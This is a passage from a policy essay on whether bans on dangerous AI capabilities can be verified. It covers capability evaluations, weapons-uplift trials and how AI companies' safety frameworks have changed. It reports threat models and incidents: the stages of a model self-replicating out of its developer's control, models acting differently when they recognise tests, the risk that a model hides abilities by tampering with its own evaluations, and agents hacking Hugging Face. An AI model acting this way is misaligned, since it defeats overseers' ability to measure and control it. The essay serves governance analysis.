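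Delegates have argued more about definitions and legal status than about inspections. In September 2025 they were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from June 2026.

The closest thing to verification in these talks is a proposal that states review the legality of their own new weapons, which many must already do under a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects to wording that would give these reviews and other preventive measures less weight than the rest of the text. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), the draft also states that responsibility can't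 pass to machines and refers to a chain of human command. A clear chain of command could help a court decide whom to hold responsible for an unlawful strike. But neither the reviews nor the chain of command would give a rival army much reason to believe that a person had chosen the target, so compliance would be hard to verify even if the text were legally binding.

Drones have also become harder to regulate as they have spread. Vaynman and Volpe judge that states could limit them until 2006, but place them in the dead zone after that because military drones came to resemble the commercial ones that many industries use.

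### Where AI software differs from missiles

The trade-off between transparency and security is especially severe for AI models. An inspector at a missile plant may learn some secrets but can't steal a missile. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the capability itself. Inspectors therefore need enough access to test a model properly without being able to copy it.

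A capability also has no known equivalent of the neutrons that revealed an SS-20. Vaynman and Volpe imagine the signs of military use "buried within the opaque source code", but an inspector would learn little from source code, because most of what a model can do depends on its weights. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to produce evidence all experts would accept. Destruction is harder to verify too. Inspectors could watch a crew cut up a missile and know it was gone, but a developer that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy.

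In other respects AI may be easier to inspect than missiles were. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose less risk at civilian firms in countries with a free press, because such sites hold fewer military secrets and outsiders already know more about them. Several leading AI laboratories fit that description, although less well as armed forces come to rely on their models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. These preparations include ways to check computing hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial verification system that states can expand quickly once they have the political will. Baker writes mainly about AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, while Vaynman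 and Volpe write about software. Both could be right, in which case states could verify limits on computing power but not on what a model has learnt to do.

The arms control record is also a poor guide to what a government can do at home. Arms inspections endanger a state because the inspectors work for a possible enemy. A national regulator poses no military threat to the laboratories it inspects. It can enter without their consent and prosecute an inspector who leaks their secrets. The trade-off could therefore rule out a treaty between the United States and China limiting what their models can do, but each government could still impose the same limit on its own companies.

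## Why is a dangerous capability hard to establish, even with access to the model?

Even a national regulator, which can send staff into a laboratory that would never admit a foreign inspector, may not learn what the laboratory's models can do. Capabilities are hidden for two reasons: outsiders usually can't run an unreleased model, and even the developer, who can, may not know everything it is able to do. A developer can therefore have a model that breaches a capability limit and sincerely believe that it doesn't, whereas police who scan faces know they are doing it.

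### From a threat to a score

Developers and governments look for dangerous capabilities with capability evaluations, which usually have five steps:

1. The testers choose a threat, such as a model that escapes its developer's control.
2. They break the threat into tasks that a model can attempt safely.
3. They give the model instructions, time and a scaffold, which is software that connects it to tools and helps it to plan.
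4. They score the results.
5. They compare the score with a threshold.

For the third step, testers often use a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. It also tested versions from several points in training. Some did better on weapons-related tests and others on tests of hacking or autonomy, so Anthropic counted the highest score any version reached.

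Many of these tests can only rule a capability out. A model that fails the easy parts of a job almost certainly can't do the whole job, but passing them doesn't prove that a model can.

### Can a model copy itself?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomous replication. RepliBench divides replication into four stages: getting money and computers, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, running the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running.

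Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task, but on only nine groups in their hardest versions. AISI concluded that none of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of replicating. By the end of 2025 it was reporting success rates above 60% for two leading models, though it still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. Models have improved so fast at software tasks since then that these results are weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

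An average score is also a poor guide to whether a model can replicate, because replication requires completing every stage. A model that always completes three of the four stages but can't get past an identity check when renting a computer would score 75% and be unable to replicate. If somebody lent it an account, it could replicate without having improved.

The only conclusive test for this red line would be to let a model try to escape, which the red line exists to prevent. Testers therefore have to use simulated banks, networks and cloud companies, which may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that models can break into real computers, but replication also requires a model to install its own weights there and keep them running.

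### Does a model help people make weapons?

How much a model helps people build weapons depends on the people as well as the software, so the best evidence comes from controlled trials. Researchers give one group of volunteers a model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well they do on harmless or hypothetical versions of the work.

Early trials found that access to a model gave people little extra help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an OpenAI trial in which GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild advantage, which could have been due to chance. It also cites an exercise by RAND, an American research institute, that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes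 that the RAND exercise involved only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023.

Two larger studies of models from mid-2025 had different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Novices with models also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and found no significant difference between those with and without models in how many completed the core tasks.

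Developers also run their own smaller trials. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could help trained biologists come up with new methods. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a trial that tested whether the company's new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than the existing model Kimi K3 did.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
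|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 100 | Written tasks | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | 20 biologists with PhDs | Written research plans | About twice the score with the model |
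| Reflection, Beam | 20 | A written plan | No significant difference between the two models |

These results are all less firm than they look. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people did six of the eight sets of problems, so the result depends heavily on a few individuals. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but a non-significant result from 20 people can't rule out a large effect.

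The laboratory trial was the largest of its kind, but it also produced too little evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Only nine of the 153 participants did, four with models and five without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect in mid-2025, but it is compatible with models doing anything from slightly hindering people to helping them substantially.

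One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work takes practical skill that a chatbot can't teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, which is that the models often gave bad advice. In one task, 56 people with models seemed to have chosen the right materials and 12 succeeded, a success rate of 21% for the practical part. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the rate could be as high as 41%. It might be lower for the others, since people who plan well may also be more careful at the bench.

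This matters because software updates can fix bad advice faster than they can give people practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, and they think a new trial could find more uplift. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says rigorous long trials don't fit commercial release schedules, and recommends running new trials every six months. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, so a regulator who waited for them would have been judging outdated models.

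Anthropic's assessments of its own models have become more worrying. In September 2026 it judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It had reached the same verdict on new weapons for an earlier model, Mythos 5, but called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By Anthropic's own assessment, a ban on all weapons uplift would make Mythos 5.1 illegal. The table of predictions scored weapons uplift "no" for leaving a trace outside the laboratory, which is too pessimistic when a developer publishes its findings.

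### What a score leaves open

A low score may only mean that the testers failed to elicit the model's full ability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using models, so the novices were adding mistakes or failing to ask for what they needed. Better instructions, a better scaffold or further training can also raise a model's score later. For example, when Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to make a piece of code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one. Models also increasingly recognise tests and act on that recognition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that this awareness had shaped a choice, against 32% to 36% for three other recent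 models.

High scores can also mislead. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities (METR, 2026), yet a few months later the laboratory trial, which included o3, showed no clear benefit. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, because the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials.

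Tests also stop being useful as models improve. If a model passes nearly every test, testers can no longer tell whether it is just above the threshold or far beyond it. They can write harder tests, but those take longer to build and check, and the abilities that matter most, such as carrying out a vaguely defined project over several weeks, are the hardest to test.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

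Anthropic ran into this problem when deciding whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This capability bears on the red line against systems that improve themselves without human approval, because a model that can do AI research could do much of the work of improving its successors. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so they no longer gave useful evidence that it lacked the capability. In one test, for instance, it made code run 427 times faster, exceeding the threshold of 300 times, which Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work.

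Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolds and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who disagreed with the majority. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as none out of 16.

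Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the five never directly withdrew their answer. The survey's wording was a bigger problem, because the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who saw no chance at all.

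METR also objected that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could accelerate dangerously, and a survey about whether the model could replace a researcher would not detect the acceleration.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the evidence it published was not enough to establish it.

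In February, Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and thought a model in the near future would probably cross the threshold. It also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had debugged the software for Opus 4.6's evaluations with Opus 4.6 itself. Anthropic didn't think this had been a significant risk, but a model hiding an ability could in principle tamper with the tests that way. In July, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers, so by the company's own assessment the February forecast had not yet come true.

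### What would a ban have to say?

A legal ban on a capability would need to be much more detailed than the red lines on existing lists. Anthropic's trials show how much the choice of threshold matters. In one of them, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning sign, but lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both thresholds. If a group using a future model averaged three, it would trigger the warning only under the old threshold.

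The length of the trial matters too. People using the previous model, Opus 4.5, made fewer critical errors (5.6), but they had four days instead of three. A law that set a maximum score without fixing the time, tools and participants would let developers influence the result by choosing them. If the law fixed all of these, the tests would soon rely on outdated tools. The drawback of leaving the threshold to developers is that they can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons.

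A ban on weapons uplift must also specify what the model is compared with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* measures uplift against other publicly available tools, and counts only weapons that could cause at least 100 casualties. Those tools include other models, and Reflection used one as its comparison. Suppose a law forbids any model that makes a novice more than 50% likelier to succeed than existing tools do. Five successive releases could each raise the chance of success by 20% over the one before and stay legal, but together they would make novices about two and a half times as likely to succeed. Comparing every model with the internet alone would prevent this, but the law would then ban new models for giving help that people can already get from old ones.

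Lawmakers would also have to decide when a breach happens, since a dangerous capability can appear unplanned during training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. If the breach occurs as soon as the capability exists, a developer could be guilty before it could have known. If it occurs only once the developer knows, the developer has a reason not to look. Both rules discourage testing to some extent, because a test can produce written evidence of a breach that nobody would otherwise have found.

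A better rule might require developers to test at fixed points in training and, if they find the capability, to report it and stop using the model. Skipping a test would itself be an offence, and inspectors could prove that more easily than they could prove what the model can do. The law would also need to exempt testers, who deliberately remove a model's refusals and so create the version most likely to break the ban.

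### Proof before launch

Supporters of red lines would address much of this difficulty by making developers prove in advance that a model is safe, as the operators of nuclear plants must. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs, whether or not developers yet know how to reach it. Developers who couldn't provide the proof would have to redesign their systems.

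If the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer can release it when the evidence is unclear. Requiring the developer to prove that the model is safe keeps it off the market in that case. This requirement also removes the incentive to avoid testing, since a developer without test results can't get permission to release the model.

The comparison with nuclear power is weaker for the proof an AI developer could offer. Engineers can estimate a plant's chance of a meltdown by combining the known failure rates of its pumps, valves and power supplies. The estimate can still be wrong if they overlook a danger, as at Fukushima in 2011, where the tsunami was far higher than the plant's defences allowed for. Nobody can yet break an AI model down into parts with known failure rates, so a developer must rely mostly on testing the whole system.

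Showing that a model rarely gives dangerous help takes many tests. If it gives such help in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent test conversations include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true share is below p, a developer needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires n to be about 3/p. Showing that failures occur in fewer than one conversation in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and showing that they occur in fewer than one in a million takes about three million.

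Automated systems could run that many conversations, but the calculation assumes that users choose their words as the testers did. People who want dangerous help search for wordings that get round a model's refusals, and can share the ones they find. The OECD.AI article accepts that this makes statistical error bounds insufficient. Even a perfect result would show only that the model refuses to help. To prove that it cannot help, a developer would have to rule out every scaffold, instruction and round of further training that might bring out the ability.

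A regulator that insisted on nuclear standards of proof would probably have to refuse every advanced model, including harmless ones. Some supporters would accept that, but the rule would then be a ban on advanced AI in general, and the competitive pressure to break it would be correspondingly strong. A regulator that accepted less proof would have to weigh tests, trials and surveys. METR in effect did this when it reviewed Opus 4.6, although Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the company's original report. It was reassured partly by months of public use, which no developer can cite before launch. A strict regulator would have blocked a model that METR now considers very unlikely to cause this kind of catastrophe.

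Developers could gather some of this evidence by releasing a model to a small group first. But a capability limit applies from the moment the model exists, and staff may use it internally for months before any customer does. A requirement for proof would therefore also have to apply before internal deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes a review the company carries out at that stage, so a regulator could ask for the evidence then.

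## Have AI companies kept their own capability limits under competition?

Some AI developers limit their own models through safety frameworks, which are published policies that say what safeguards a company will apply, or whether it will halt, when a model reaches certain capabilities. These frameworks are the closest existing thing to capability limits. They were entirely voluntary for most of their short history, though some laws now require companies to publish and follow one. They are therefore a direct test of how competition affects limits on capabilities that outsiders can't see.

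In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. This comes close to a red line, but each company sets its own thresholds and may change them, and the agreement appointed no one to decide whether a company had crossed one.

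### Four promises and what became of them

Anthropic had made such a promise before Seoul, in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause.

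In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that only models with a risk score of "high" or below, after safeguards, could "continue to be developed". Two months later, it replaced the score with a judgement in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks if a model under development reaches the top level, "Critical". The change was limited, since the old rule also let development continue once safeguards had brought the score down, but "sufficiently" leaves more to the company's leaders than a fixed score did.

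The same revision added a clause allowing OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). OpenAI made this conditional on first confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

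| Company | Did it promise to stop? | What happened to the promise? | Is there a clause about rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, from 2023: "not to train or deploy" without adequate safeguards | Since February 2026 it promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | Yes: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", of its advice to the industry |
| OpenAI | Yes, from 2023: no further development above a "high" score after safeguards | Since April 2025 it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks | Yes: it may "adjust" its requirements |
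| Google DeepMind | Partly: in 2024 it said it would pause or take other precautions if a model outran its safeguards | In 2025 it made release of such a model depend on an internal body accepting a case for its safety | Yes, from February 2025: its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them |
| xAI (August 2025 framework) | No general promise to halt training; it set targets for released models, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries | It had no such promise to withdraw | It would not need one to keep training |

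A framework's thresholds can also depend on what rivals release, even if the framework never mentions them. In February 2025 Meta defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable the catastrophe and might drop back below the threshold. Anthropic avoids this problem in its current threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons by comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so later releases don't change the baseline.

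### Why Anthropic stopped promising to stop

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. These can differ greatly. For instance, Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to show that even the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing their models. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on that kind of security.

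Anthropic attributes the change to competition. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

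This prisoner's dilemma argument is respectable, and Anthropic has acted in a way consistent with believing it. In June it asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, with fines tied to global revenue, according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026). But the argument also serves the interests of the company making it, and it rests on a guess about how much good a careful developer does by continuing to compete. Anthropic ended its promise over the mere prospect of competitive pressure, since it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

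Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, it has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that case. Anthropic will then match their precautions.

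Neither promise covers the most likely situation, a close race in which nobody is sure how careful the others are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first promise would seldom apply for long. The second depends on information that rivals have little reason to share. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors, all careful, and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, it will have strong evidence about all five only about a third of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

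In the repeated game between two laboratories, each held back until it detected cheating. Anthropic's policy commits the company to match rivals' precautions only once it has evidence that they are being careful. The two rules lead to much the same behaviour when both sides can see everything, but when they can see little, a laboratory in the game mostly holds back, while a company under Anthropic's policy is mostly free to go ahead. Poor visibility can therefore weaken a capability limit even if nobody breaks it, because companies won't promise restraint that they can't see others matching.

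Anthropic has kept some checks on itself. It says that whatever competitors do, it will maintain at least its present protections against the use of its models to make known biological and chemical weapons. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and a separate trust must both approve. It can also still pause for any reason.

### Changes put down to better understanding

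Companies have also changed their frameworks for reasons they say are unrelated to competition. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both relaxed their limits on autonomous replication, which is the subject of a proposed red line. Anthropic's first policy treated this capability as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the capability, at the level it first chose, didn't call for the stronger safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI similarly put autonomous replication among the risks it would study rather than those that automatically require safeguards.

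The reasons are plausible. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, hardly anyone had experience testing for such dangers, and some of its rules turned out to be poor. For example, it required a full round of evaluations every three months, and found that this pushed staff to test often instead of well. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy's web page that one round finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and then extended the interval between rounds to six months.

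Some revisions tightened the rules. In 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2025 it added one for AI that helps state weapons programmes. In April 2026 it gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports.

The timing of some rule changes gives some reason for suspicion. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said it mainly worried about large numbers of people getting around a released model's safeguards, and that theft by an employee would add little to that risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework,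 most of which dated from 2023, because models were reaching the framework's thresholds.

A company has the most reason to relax a limit just before the limit would start to hold it back. That is also when the company learns the most about whether the limit was sensible, because it is applying it to a real model for the first time. An outsider who sees only the old and new versions of the limit and the stated reason for the change can't easily tell whether the company wanted to avoid the constraint or had learned that the limit was flawed.

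Legal requirements seem to have countered competitive pressure in at least one case. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules and keeps the older framework as the foundation. The new document has four sets of risk tiers, including one for "harmful manipulation". These match the four risks that developers are told to assess under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

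### Restraint that cost something

Companies have accepted disadvantages to keep their limits, even though no outsider could have forced them to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it wasn't sure the model had crossed its threshold for helping people build weapons, but it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at hacking, although it said its policy didn't require this. It gave the model to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

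OpenAI faced its largest test in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still under development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training. It also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

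OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released the model widely with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI appears to have followed its framework, which calls for safeguards at this level rather than a halt. But OpenAI itself judged whether those safeguards were good enough.

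On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. At the pace METR measured for software tasks, the length of task a rival's models can handle would grow by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

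Investors didn't punish Anthropic for this. Its shares rose by about 7% when trading opened, although a single morning's price can move for many reasons. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes another reward for caution. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in it. This incentive works only for practices that recruits have heard of, so it does little to encourage precautions that companies keep secret.

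In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. The size of Anthropic's sacrifices also gives reason for caution. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help develop its successor, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days on its own. He also rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

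In these episodes, companies held back when nobody could have caught them. That counts against the strict version of the claim's first premise, that a ban holds under competition only if those tempted to break it expect others to find out. But the known training delays have lasted weeks, less than the few months that usually separate the leading companies, so they don't show what a company would do if its own rule required it to fall a year behind.

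### The dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies also make promises about how customers may use their models. If bans on visible uses are easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, these promises should be easier to keep, but the record is mixed. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

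Anthropic resisted much stronger pressure. In 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces were using its Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted that its AI suppliers permit all lawful uses. Officials said they did not intend to use AI for either purpose, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that the law did not yet account for what AI can infer about people from data the government can buy.

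The Pentagon set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused to yield, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to its supply chain, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

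Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks. It said it had secured the same two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But its published wording on autonomous weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so the government could loosen the limit by changing its policy. OpenAI tightened the wording on domestic surveillance a few days later, after criticism.

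Anthropic kept its limits on use in the same week that it gave up its promise to stop development unilaterally. This fits the claim that use bans last longer, but observability doesn't explain it well, because both decisions were public and outsiders could check neither promise in practice. The difference in what Anthropic stood to lose explains more. Keeping the use limits put at risk a contract whose maximum value was between 1% and 2% of the company's annual revenue at the time, although the government's retaliation threatened much more business than that. Stopping development while rivals continued could have meant losing its place among the leading companies. Keeping the use limits also won Anthropic admirers among customers and staff, whereas few people would have noticed a halt in training.

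Some uses of AI are also hard to observe. On a classified network, the customer controls the computers, the records and the list of people allowed to see them. A supplier whose software runs entirely on the customer's machines may not learn what people ask it. In February 2026 newspapers reported that the American military had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said it could not comment on whether any specific operation had involved its model.

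OpenAI responded by keeping its models in a cloud service, with its own filters running and some of its engineers cleared to see the work. This should let it see more than it could with a contract clause alone. But a request to find patterns in phone records looks the same whether a court has approved the search or the records cover half a city. To tell the difference, the engineers would need to know where the data came from and what analysts did with the answer. If they found a breach, secrecy laws would stop them from telling the public. On the four tests of observability, a forbidden use on a classified network does about as badly as a forbidden capability in a laboratory. The culprit is obvious, but nobody outside sees a trace or can prove anything without the culprit's help.

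### Which promises could an outsider check?

Outsiders can most easily check promises to publish. Anthropic says it will issue a risk report every three to six months and disclose each redaction in the public version, so anyone can notice a missing report. Outsiders can also check restrictions on release by trying to open an account, and can test some of the safeguards on a released model.

Outsiders can't check most promises about training. Only Anthropic knows the schedule against which a six-week delay is measured, and only its staff can see when its 14-day waiting period begins. Press coverage in November differed on what had stopped. Lotz wrote of a delay to training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote of a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic may have done both, but outsiders could confirm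 only the second.

Promises that the company grades itself fall between these. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026 the company met a goal, due by January, of finding ways round its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The goal and deadline are public, so Anthropic can't quietly change them, but readers have to rely on the company for the comparison. Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, though not of whether its decisions were sound.

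The promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to stop have not lasted by the test used for the eight predictions, under which a red line lasts only if nobody has weakened it. Both companies rewrote their rules in public, and Anthropic published its reasons in a changelog. Little secret cheating is known, though some may have gone undetected. A company that can lawfully change a rule by giving notice the same day has little need to break it secretly, and better monitoring would not change that.

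Outside evaluators alone would not fix this problem. In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that evaluators also need common standards, a way to report failed tests and a rule that companies must fix what the tests find. Without that rule, an evaluator could tell a company that its model had crossed a threshold, and the company might decide that the threshold was in the wrong place.

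## What can governments see inside AI laboratories?

Governments can now require AI companies to disclose some of the information they used to share only by choice. But governments' powers are weakest over models that a company uses internally but never releases, and regulators still get most of their information from the companies.

### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

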